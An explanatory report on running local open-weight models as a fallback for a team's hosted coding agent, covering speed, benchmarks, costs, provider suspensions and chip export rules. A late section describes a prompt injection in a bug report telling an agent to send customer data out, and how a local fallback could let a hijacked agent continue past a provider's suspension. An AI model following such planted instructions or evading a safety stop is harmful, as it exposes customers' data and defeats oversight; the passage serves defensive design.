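All 180 billion parameters take up storage, so the model needs 360 GB at 16 bits per parameter and about 90 GB at four. In a discussion on Qwen's page for the model, a user reported that the four-bit version wouldn't run on a desktop with 96 GB of memory. The two-bit version did, but another user doubted that anything below four bits was good enough for agents. The lookup table accounts for more than a quarter of the total, and the table might work from slower memory or even a fast disk because the model only looks up values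 in it.

### How fast it runs

To produce a token, the machine has to read every weight the model uses for that token, along with the part of the stored context it needs. Memory bandwidth, the amount of data the machine can read per second, therefore sets a ceiling:

highest tokens per second = memory bandwidth / bytes read per token

Suppose the team buys a workstation with 128 GB of memory and a bandwidth of 250 GB per second:

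| | Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters stored | 27 billion | 180 billion |
| Parameters used per token | 27 billion | 6 billion |
| Weights at four bits | 17 GB | 90 GB |
| Context of 118,000 tokens | 7.7 GB | 3.0 GB |
| Read for each new token | 24.7 GB | 3.1 GB |
| Highest speed | 10 tokens per second | 80 tokens per second |

Flash-Next reads so little for each token because it reads only selected parts of a long context in detail. On this machine, the larger model is eight times as fast, as long as it fits.

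Real speeds can be much lower than the ceiling set by memory bandwidth. The RTX 5090 reads 1.8 TB per second, so it could in theory run Qwen3.8-27B at about 106 tokens per second with a short context. Tom's Hardware measured 20 tokens per second with vLLM and almost three times as many with SGLang. Two cards reached 70 to 80 with vLLM, and multi-token prediction raised that to between 100 and 110. With this method, the model guesses several tokens and then checks them together, so one pass over the weights can yield more than one token. The two-card system would cost over $13,000.

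An agent also has to wait for the model to process its input before each reply begins. If the machine processes 1,000 tokens per second, reading the 118,000-token context takes about two minutes. Reprocessing everything at every step would add 58 minutes to the 50-step job. If the server keeps the keys and values from the previous step, it only has to process new text, and the waits total two minutes for the whole job. At long contexts, llama.cpp took roughly 30 minutes to produce its first token on the RTX 5090, but Tom's Hardware suspects a bug because the older RTX 3090 didn't have the problem.

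Summarizing a long history can be slow on local hardware because the model may have to reread the whole history when it is longest. In *Local LLM Realities*, Lanham recommends replacing old tool outputs with short placeholders, which needs no model call. However, each replacement invalidates the cache, so the harness should replace many outputs at once instead of one at every step.

On the 250 GB workstation, Qwen3.8-27B would need at least 36 minutes to generate the 25,000 output tokens of a typical job, and Flash-Next would need about five. Including the two minutes of input processing per job, the team's 13 nightly jobs would take more than eight hours on Qwen3.8-27B and about an hour and a half on Flash-Next. Long hidden reasoning could easily double either total.

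Sub-agents may not save any time. Lanham notes that Ollama queues simultaneous requests, so five sub-agents have to wait their turn, while vLLM can process them together. Sub-agents also share memory. *What a Local LLM Can Do in 2026* (Lasn, 2026) found that a llama.cpp server with room for 16,384 tokens gave each of four simultaneous requests only 4,096.

### How far local models trail hosted ones

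Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about four months on average. Most people can't run these open-weight models at home. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters and takes up about 1.56 TB. The Tom's Hardware article *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that vLLM's developers call for at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 data center chips to run it.

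Epoch AI earlier estimated that the lag was 6 to 12 months for models that fit on one gaming graphics card. It warned that the real lag might be longer because developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks.

The small model Qwen3.8-27B's skills seem to carry over less well to unfamiliar tasks than Kimi K3's. In August, Qwen3.8-27B scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, one point behind a model with 28 times as many parameters. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, called this "truly astonishing". Artificial Analysis has since changed the tests, and its *Qwen3.8 27B* now gives the model a score of 20. The new tests are harder for all models, but Kimi K3's score only fell from 57 to 44.

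The most relevant test for the team is one that Ding, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *WildClawBench*, ran inside OpenClaw. It has 60 tasks, such as negotiating a meeting time over several emails or getting undocumented code to work, and a task can take more than 60 tool calls. These are some of the scores from summer 2026:

| Model | Where it can run | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Provider's servers only | 67.2% |
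| Claude Opus 4.8 | Provider's servers only | 64.7% |
| Kimi K3 | Large server | 54.5% |
| GLM 5.2 | Large server | 54.2% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | Workstation | 47.6% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | Workstation | 43.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Workstation | 37.6% |

The best workstation model scored about 20 points below the best hosted model and 7 points below the best model that needs a server. OpenAI, Anthropic and Qwen have released newer models since then, so the exact gap is out of date. Scores also depend on the harness. MiMo V2 Pro, an open-weight model from Xiaomi, scored 29.9 percent in Claude Code, 40.2 percent in OpenClaw and 48.1 percent in Hermes. A team could gain several points by trying its local model in another harness.

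Qwen's own results for its newer models look better. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of difficult coding tasks, Qwen3.8-27B scored 61.7 percent and Flash-Next 62.5, compared with 53.4 for Claude Opus 4.6. But Qwen corrected faulty tasks before testing its own models and used the published score for Opus. It also gave its models a context of 256,000 tokens, several times what Tom's Hardware could fit on one RTX 5090 with the faster programs. Flash-Next has a larger lead over Qwen3.8-27B on other tests. It leads by 58.7 to 42.2 on DeepSWE, another coding benchmark, by 55.7 to 33.4 on a set of professional job tasks, and by 73.5 to 67.1 on Toolathlon, which tests the use of real tools.

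Small models are much better at single tool calls than at whole jobs. Lasn ran three sizes of Google's Gemma 4 on a laptop, and each passed 13 or 14 of 14 tool-call checks. Only the smallest model attempted the six checks of a complete agent loop, and it passed three without reasoning and five with it. But reasoning hurt the largest model when it wrote code. It wrote ten working functions out of ten in 51 seconds without reasoning, and five out of ten in 14 minutes with it.

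*Should SLMs be in the Driver's Seat?* (2026) reviews earlier work on small language models and concludes that they aren't yet suited to running general agent tasks alone. The systems that succeeded relied on a small fixed set of tools, training examples chosen for the task, or a separate step that narrowed the choice of tools. The team's agent could easily manage with a small fixed set of tools if its local version only reads, labels and compares bug reports.

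*Local Qwen isn't a worse Opus, it's a different tool* (Ellis, 2026) describes using local models in a small software company. The models have been valuable enough to pay for an expensive graphics card, but Ellis still doesn't trust them unsupervised, mainly because they hallucinate and get stuck in infinite loops. Both problems are worst when a model is quantized to fit a consumer card. An unattended agent therefore needs the repetition check described earlier even more when its model is local, although a loop then wastes time and electricity instead of metered tokens.

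### Three ways to combine local and hosted models

The simplest design leaves the local model idle until the agent loses access to the hosted model, then gives the local model all the work. The harness can use the provider's error codes to decide when to switch, doing so immediately if the account is suspended but waiting an hour or so if the provider is overloaded.

This design often fails because nobody uses the fallback until it is needed. By then, an update may have broken it, or other programs may have taken its memory. Loading the model can also take memory from other programs. When other jobs on Lasn's laptop had left 6 to 11 GB free, loading a 10 GB model killed the compilers those jobs were using. An interrupted job may also be too large to hand over whole. By step 30, the team's job has a history of 78,000 tokens, about twice what an RTX 5090 held under SGLang, so the harness would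 have to pass on a summary or just the files. The local model will also attempt tasks that are too hard for it.

A local-first agent runs most steps on the local model and sends the hard ones to a hosted model. Many routers choose a model once, when the request arrives. *Hera* (2026) argues that this works poorly for long jobs because the difficulty changes from step to step. Reading a file is easy, for example, but working out why a test fails may be hard.

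*Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026) measured the difference with a router named StepGate. It estimates how uncertain the small model is about each action and passes the doubtful ones to a larger model. These are the results on tasks with several steps:

| Method | Actions by the larger model | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Small model only | 0% | 48% |
| One choice per task | About 30% | 57% |
| Random choice at each step | About 30% | 60% |
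| StepGate | 30% | 69% |
| Larger model only | 100% | 82% |

StepGate closed 62 percent of the gap between the two models with 30 percent of the larger model's actions. Choosing steps at random did slightly better than choosing once per task, which supports deciding at each step. The experiment used scripted tasks and two old models from one family, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. Both would run on a laptop, so the result may not carry over to a 27-billion-parameter model backed by Claude Fable 5.2.

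The hosted model can also advise local agents. In one experiment in *Large Language Models over Networks* (2026), small local agents had 50 steps to finish a task and a limited number of calls to a hosted model. Each call, and each message to another agent, used a step, so the agents had to decide when advice was worth a step. With a generous allowance of calls, teams of three or four agents did worse than teams of two.

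Local-first designs fail when the small model gives a wrong answer with high confidence. Strathweb's *SLM-default, LLM-fallback pattern with Agent Framework and Azure AI Foundry* has a small model rate its own answer from 1 to 10 and turns to a cloud model if the rating is below 8. In the demonstration, the small model solved the puzzle of ferrying a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river, then contradicted its own steps by leaving the goat on the wrong bank. It rated the answer 9, so the system didn't call the cloud model. Strathweb calls self-rating a naive check and suggests automatic tests instead, such as whether a database query runs without errors. The project's tests already give the team's agent a good check, since it can run them and escalate when they fail.

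When the hosted model is unavailable, the router cannot send it the hard steps. In the StepGate experiment, this would reduce the share of tasks completed from 69 to 48 percent. The router is still somewhat useful because it can identify which steps the harness should set aside.

A cloud-first agent with a reduced local mode avoids some of these problems. The hosted model normally does all the work, and the team lists in advance the tasks the local model may do. When hosted access fails, the harness switches to the local model and checks that each task is on the list before starting it. The local model could label bug reports, identify possible duplicates and summarize error logs, while fixes wait in the queue.

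The list can be wrong, and people may not notice that the agent has switched models. tianpan.co warns against silent fallback because nobody can tell which model did the work when quality drops. The harness should announce the switch and mark every label and summary with the name of the model that produced it, so that a person or the hosted model can recheck them later. This is probably the best design for the team, since small models do well on short tasks with a fixed format and much less well on long repairs.

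### When the hardware pays for itself

The break-even time for owned hardware is:

days = hardware price / (daily API cost avoided − daily running cost)

A $4,000 machine that saves $20 a day and costs $1 a day to run pays for itself in about 211 days (4,000 / 19). A dollar a day is realistic for a machine that draws 250 watts around the clock, since it uses 6 kilowatt-hours a day, which cost about $1 at 17 cents per kilowatt-hour.

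The result depends heavily on what the team compares the machine with. A DGX Spark, Nvidia's small AI workstation, costs about $5,000. The team's 13 nightly jobs cost $22.88 on Claude Opus 5.5. Suppose that Opus produces a working fix 60 percent of the time and the local model 45 percent, and that a fix is worth $10:

| Comparison | Net saving per night | Break-even time |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, ignoring the difference in quality | $21.88 | 229 days |
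| Opus 5.5, counting the lost fixes | $2.38 | 5.8 years |
| The same open-weight model, rented | $5.07 | 2.7 years |

The last row uses the hosted price that Artificial Analysis lists for Qwen3.8-27B, which is $0.50 per million input tokens and $3.00 per million output tokens, with 80 percent off cached input. At those prices, a job would cost about 47 cents. This is the fairest comparison because both options produce the same fixes. Much of the apparent saving from local hardware therefore comes from using a cheaper model, which the team could do without buying hardware.

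Owned hardware suits constant use because most of its cost is fixed. Spread over three years, the $5,000 machine costs $4.57 a day, or 35 cents a job if it does 13 jobs every night. If it did one job a week, each would cost $32. A provider avoids this problem by sharing its machines among many customers.

Most companies that have bought hardware use it heavily. Alex Lisle, chief technology officer of the cybersecurity company Reality Defender, runs four DGX Sparks, according to IT Brew's *The case for bringing AI compute in-house (and on a road trip)*. One model writes code and others criticize it for eight or nine rounds. This process used millions of tokens when Lisle tried it with hosted models. Ellis's card paid for itself in two or three months.

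Even a busy machine may not pay for itself. Parker Johnston of the technology company Insight told IT Brew that his agents can work from 6 p.m. to 6 a.m. He reported using 11 million tokens in 90 minutes on a much larger workstation. At 68 cents per million, the average price Ramp's customers paid in September 2026, those tokens would cost $7.48. Running the workstation at that rate for twelve hours a night would save about $60, so it would have to cost less than about $22,000 to pay for itself in a year, even with no running costs.

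A local machine saves much less if it is used only in rare emergencies. If the team lost all hosted access for 19 days, the length of the Fable 5 shutdown, the local model would produce fixes worth about $1,090 after electricity costs. With one such shutdown a year, the $5,000 machine would take more than four and a half years to pay for itself, and a second provider would cover most shutdowns for very little money. Buying a machine only for emergencies makes sense if a shutdown would cost the team far more than $1,090, or if work must continue without an internet connection. A team that already owns a suitable computer needs little more than time to set up and test the fallback.

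### What the team still depends on

A team that runs a model on local hardware doesn't need a provider for each call, but it still depends on other people's software, power and services. For example, the model's license must allow the team's use. *Best Open Source LLMs (2026)* (2026) lists Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0, which allows commercial use. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 have custom licenses, which a company should read before relying on either model. A developer could also release its next model under stricter terms or not at all, leaving the team with an aging one.

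Updates fix bugs, but they can also introduce new ones or malicious code. Bartlett (2026), in *Qwen's coding model came last. Then I read its answers*, warned in November that attackers had hijacked two releases of Microsoft's agent framework. The altered versions searched for passwords and access keys each time Python started. The team should keep a copy of the last working version and test updates on another machine. The copy should include the weights, because a program that checks a website for a newer model at startup may fail when the website is unreachable.

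A power cut at the office stops a local model but not a hosted one, although the team's harness is on the same office network and would stop as well. A battery can give the harness time to save its work. Many of the agent's tools need the internet. If the connection fails, the local model can still read the copy of the code on the laptop but can't fetch new bug reports from GitHub or email a customer.

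Someone also has to look after the machine. According to Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*, running open-weight models internally makes the company responsible for infrastructure, security, updates and compliance. In a five-person team, this work may fall to one developer, who could be on vacation when the fallback is needed. Two hours of that developer's time each month could cost more than the machine's electricity.

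### Testing the fallback

The team can find most of these problems by running a drill, perhaps every three months and after any change to the model, the harness or the serving software. The drill should use a copy of the project, a test inbox and old bug reports with known answers. Beforehand, the team should write down how many tasks the local model must get right and how long it may take.

1. Start a normal job and block the hosted provider's address in the middle of a model call, leaving the rest of the internet on. The harness should save the job, announce the switch and load the local model.
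2. Repeat this during a tool call that sends an email. The test inbox should receive one copy.
3. Give the local model ten labeling tasks and one long context of the size it would meet in a real job. Record the accuracy, the wait before the first word and the number of tokens per second.
4. Give it a repair that isn't on its list. The harness should put the repair in the queue.
5. Disconnect the internet completely and restart the machine. The model should load from the disk without contacting anyone.
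6. Restore the connection. The hosted model should work through the queue at a controlled pace without repeating finished work.

Someone who didn't build the fallback should run the drill from the written instructions. The record should show which model handled each task. tianpan.co points out that a test can pass just because the agent returned an answer, even if a small local model answered incorrectly on a question that needed a larger model. If the local model labels nine reports in ten correctly but takes 20 minutes to start on a long one, the team can keep labeling on its list of fallback tasks and shorten the context before the next drill.

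## Revocable access as a safeguard and as a source of power

Providers can stop abuse by cutting off an agent's access, but the same power makes them unreliable suppliers. A local fallback keeps the team's agent working after a cutoff. This helps if the cutoff was due to a billing fault or a mistaken suspension, but not if the provider stopped the agent because an attacker had taken control of it.

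### What a provider can stop

In October 2026 OpenAI banned ChatGPT accounts behind two covert influence campaigns, which KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), an NPR story, describes. The Russian operators ran a fake think tank in Latin America and said they had posed as an educational authority in Peru to trick schools into holding activities about Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews. At least one event took place, and after a Polish news report about it, a member of the European Parliament suggested banning Bandera's supporters from entry. The Iranian operators invented seven authors and placed almost 100 articles.

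The Russians used ChatGPT mostly to write reports for their superiors, and this helped OpenAI catch them. If they had used an open-weight model on their own computers, no provider would have seen the reports. Hosting a model therefore lets a company notice abuse as well as end it.

The bans had limited effects. Qazinform's *OpenAI disrupts Russian, Iranian AI-enabled influence operations* reports that OpenAI closed the accounts and shared information with authorities. But the groups mostly used methods that predated generative AI, so they could presumably continue with more effort. One fake author's posts were still on the US site Daily Kos when NPR published its story. Banned groups also come back. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a ban on a Russian operation that the company had already written about a year earlier and that was also making videos with other companies' AI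 tools.

A provider can also correct a hosted model for everyone at once, as Anthropic did when it added a classifier to Fable 5. The developer of a downloadable model can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone install it or delete the old one, even if the old one turns out to be dangerous.

Anthropic relied on this difference when it released Fable 5. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company says that probably no provider can prevent every jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards. It therefore tried to make jailbreaks narrow or expensive, and monitored use so that it could shut down attacks quickly. For this monitoring, it required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days, which reduced their privacy.

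### Who bears the loss

The provider decides whom to cut off, but a mistake mostly harms the customer. Belo, for example, lost its accounts for about 15 hours over an apparent false positive. Even an accurate detector can produce many false positives because most customers are honest. Suppose a provider has a million business accounts, of which 1,000 are abusive. Its detector catches 95 percent of the abusive accounts and wrongly flags one honest account in 1,000. It would flag 950 abusive accounts and 999 honest ones. If the provider suspended every flagged account without human review, more than half of the suspended customers would be innocent.

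Dependence also weakens a customer's bargaining position. The team spends about $8,350 a year on its 13 nightly jobs. If switching providers would take $4,000 of a developer's time, the current provider could raise prices by almost half before switching to a rival at the old price would save the team money within a year. A second provider that the team has already tested removes most of that cost, so it is useful even in a year without outages.

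Customers have even less influence over a government. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq (2026), the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with the June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order concerned foreign nationals, but American customers lost access too because Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality.

Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality, presumably to comply with such orders. If the company can sort users by nationality, a future order could cut off only foreigners. That would spare many customers, but it would also make the order easier for the government to impose and perhaps to keep in force.

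### Positions after June 2026

The US government formally treated review of new models as voluntary. An executive order of June 2 let developers submit advanced models for up to 30 days of security review before release and expressly created no licensing requirement. Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed a licensing requirement on Anthropic by letter. When the department lifted the controls, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5" (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). The White House had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners at first. OpenAI said such a process shouldn't become the long-term default.

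Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but says it should do so under a statute that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It argues that if a narrow jailbreak were sufficient grounds for recalling a model, no company could release a new one.

In October the company circulated a draft bill that would put this into law. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, and no other agency could suspend a model.

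By Anthropic's account of the evidence, a few minor software flaws, the June order would have failed this test. But the export control bureau, BIS, is part of the Commerce Department, so the reported wording doesn't settle whether Commerce could still send such a letter without going to court. Anthropic would also be subject to the law it drafted. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives. That bill would also let the government halt dangerous deployments, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*

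European officials treated the shutdown as a problem of dependence. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*, a European Commission spokesperson said that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners". Austria's state secretary for digitalization, Alexander Pröll, proposed bringing Anthropic's headquarters to the European Union, a proposal that The Decoder's *EU seeks AI independence as Austria proposes luring Anthropic to Europe* describes as unrealistic. Four months later, Reiners (2026) wrote in *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears* that the brief shutoff was still strengthening Europe's desire for AI sovereignty.

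European researchers disagree about the remedy. Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin wants Europe to build and run its own capable models. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thinks Europe can't compete with models like Fable 5 and should instead secure access through contracts tied to data center investment and backed by credible trade threats. Such a contract can't stop a determined government from cutting off access, but that government would risk losing investment and trade. Röttger's approach would also work sooner, since Europe lacks the data centers and power to train such models.

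European companies seem less worried than their governments. Francesca Musiani of France's National Centre for Scientific Research says in Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* that most still put productivity and performance ahead of full sovereignty. This may be reasonable for an individual company that loses little in a 19-day shutdown. But if they all make the same choice, a country's hospitals, banks and software firms can fail at the same time.

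Supporters of open-weight models offer a different solution. The investor Xiaoyin Qu argues that companies could run Chinese models on their own hardware, train them further on their own data and keep control. The Decoder objects that this replaces one dependence with another. That objection applies less to a model a company has already downloaded than to the next version. Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen warns against counting on commercial companies to keep releasing their weights.

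Running models also takes computing power. *AI has granted America vast new powers*, an Economist essay in The Straits Times, estimates that the United States has perhaps 15 times as much as Europe. A five-person team can run open-weight models on one workstation, but a country that wanted to move all its businesses to them would need large data centers.

### What a withdrawal achieves when other models are close

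The benefit of withdrawing a model depends on what attackers would use instead. If attacks succeed six times in 100 with that model and five times in 100 with the best alternative, withdrawing it prevents only one successful attack per 100 attempts.

Anthropic argues that other models could produce the same exploit demonstration in June. If so, the suspension prevented very little. But the government was concerned that a jailbreak could give Fable 5 the abilities of the less restricted Mythos 5, and one weak demonstration doesn't rule that out. The letter gave no details of the danger, so outsiders can't tell who was right.

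Open-weight models limit how long withdrawing access can help. Epoch AI estimates that the best of them are about four months behind the leading closed models, so an attacker with access to a large server might need to wait only that long to run a comparable model.

A delay of a few months can still matter. The Economist's essay points out that even a small advantage can be decisive in cybersecurity, because an attacker whose model finds one more flaw than the defender's can break in. Defenders could use the delay to find and repair flaws first, but only if they still have the better model. The June order took Mythos 5 away from the security partners who were using it for defense for at least two weeks. Exempting them from the start would have given the withdrawal a better chance of making people safer.

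Closing a correctly identified abusive account doesn't affect honest customers, so when that is enough, it is usually better than withdrawing the whole model. Withdrawal makes more sense when the provider can't tell dangerous requests from ordinary ones, or when one missed request could cause a catastrophe.

### When a fallback defeats a safety stop

If many companies keep a local model ready, cutting off hosted access will stop fewer harmful agents. This matters more now that agents have escaped their developers' control in several security incidents, which CNA cites as a reason for Congress's interest. One could reply that criminals can already download the same weights, so a software team's backup model gives them nothing new.

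That reply doesn't cover honest agents that attackers have hijacked. The team's agent has passwords, customer addresses and permission to change code. Suppose a stranger files a bug report with hidden instructions to send customer data to an outside address, and the hosted model follows them. The provider notices and suspends the account. A harness that treats the suspension as an outage would load the local model, give it the same history, including the hidden instructions, and keep running.

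The harness should therefore not continue an interrupted job automatically after a suspension. Switching to the local model immediately saves time if the suspension is a false alarm, but the harness has no way to detect that. It can stop the job, message the team and let the local model label new bug reports in a fresh context, without tools that send messages or change code. A person can restore the rest after checking what the agent did.

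The team can still stop a local agent by unplugging the machine, and GitHub or the email service can cancel the agent's credentials. These controls work whichever model the agent uses, but they depend on someone noticing the problem. The provider of a hosted model may notice it while the team is asleep, and the team loses that check when it switches to a local model. To compensate, it should set stricter limits on what the local agent may do.

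### What users can reasonably ask for

How much notice a provider should give depends on why it is ending access. An influence campaign given a week's warning could move its work elsewhere, so a provider has good reason to suspend suspected abusers at once. It can still explain the decision afterwards, have a person review an appeal within hours and let the customer download its history in the meantime. Price and policy changes are rarely urgent, and the one day's notice OpenClaw users received in April was hard to justify on safety grounds. A statute could also require a government to give reasons and set an expiry date, neither of which Anthropic's customers got in June.

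Two European Union laws provide some of this protection. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, covers banks, insurers, payment companies and other financial firms. The Data Act, most of which has applied since September 2025, gives cloud customers a right to switch. The table describes the version of the Data Act adopted in 2023.

| | DORA | Data Act |
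|---|---|---|
| Whom it protects | Financial firms | Customers of cloud and similar data processing services |
| Main requirements | Tested exit plans for services behind critical or important functions, and contracts with a transition period | No more than two months' notice from a customer who wants to switch, normally up to 30 days for the move, and at least 30 more to retrieve data |
| Does it cover hosted models? | Very probably, since it applies to digital services supplied on an ongoing basis | Probably in many cases, but the definition refers to shared, scalable computing resources and doesn't mention AI models |
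| Does it guarantee the same model elsewhere? | No | No |

The Data Act also bans switching charges from January 12, 2027. It limits the notice a provider may demand from a departing customer to two months, but it doesn't require the provider to give two months' notice before a suspension. The customer can take its own data, but not the provider's trade secrets, which might include the encrypted reasoning in an agent's history.

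DORA is stronger for the companies it covers. A European bank whose fraud checks depended on a hosted model would need a plan for moving them and a contract that kept the service going during the move. A payment company that used the same model only to draft marketing emails probably wouldn't, because that isn't a critical function. DORA doesn't protect the team unless it sells software to such firms, in which case they may demand an exit plan from it.

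Neither law would have kept Fable 5 running in Europe. A US provider that received an American order would have had to break either its contract or American law, and the June letter threatened criminal penalties. The exit plan would still have helped if the customer could lawfully use the substitute. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to check their promises to customers and their rules on data before rerouting work to another model, and to record when they switched. The team can make these checks in advance for its second provider.

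### The rule on remote access to chips

A government can also limit the computing power that foreign companies use to build their own models. Chinese AI companies can't freely import Nvidia's most advanced chips, but many have rented them in data centers in Southeast Asia. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank cited in Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, estimates that remote access could account for a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026.

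A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires a license to supply advanced chips to any data center that gives companies based in China, or in other countries under a US arms embargo, more than a set amount of computing power. The same limit applies to companies whose ultimate parent is based in one of those countries. The limit equals about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), and linked data centers count as one.

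The rule can also cover chips that are already abroad. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that an operator needs a license if it later begins renting them to the restricted companies. Operators that already served such customers have until February 17, 2027 to get one. A Chinese laboratory can therefore lose computing power partway through a project, even if neither it nor the data center has moved.

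The rule's legal basis is uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the rule departs from BIS's earlier advice on cloud computing, and that the bill to extend controls to remote access, which BIS had backed, hasn't become law. The rule claims more government power over rented chips but removes an existing, unenforced control on exporting model weights. The June letter to Anthropic cited other provisions.

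The effects on Chinese laboratories are still mostly predicted rather than observed. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), citing unnamed sources, reports that Z.AI missed its November target for GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters. One source attributed the delay partly to American companies' safeguards against distillation. The chip rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot, which makes Kimi K3, expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing power.

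In Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says that safeguards against distillation mainly slow the later refinement of a model, while the chip rule affects the large initial training runs. Chan expects the gap with leading US models to widen in the near term. But the rule also gives Chinese companies a reason to move to Huawei's chips, which could reduce Washington's influence over them later. The consultant Paul Triolo calls 2027 "a critical year" for learning whether those chips can sustain long training runs.

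The rule also hurts other countries. The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia’s tech ambitions* reports that most analysts expect Malaysia to lose the most, because it has gained the most from the region's data center boom. Surprisingly, the rule still lets Chinese companies lease data centers in the United States.

The team's downloaded copy of Qwen3.8-27B will keep working whatever happens to these licenses, but its successor may arrive late. Triolo names Alibaba, which makes Qwen, among the companies that rely most on overseas Nvidia chips. Developers at Chinese laboratories also worry that Washington will restrict or ban their open-weight models, according to Business Standard. A ban might make it illegal for an American company to use even a copy it had already downloaded.
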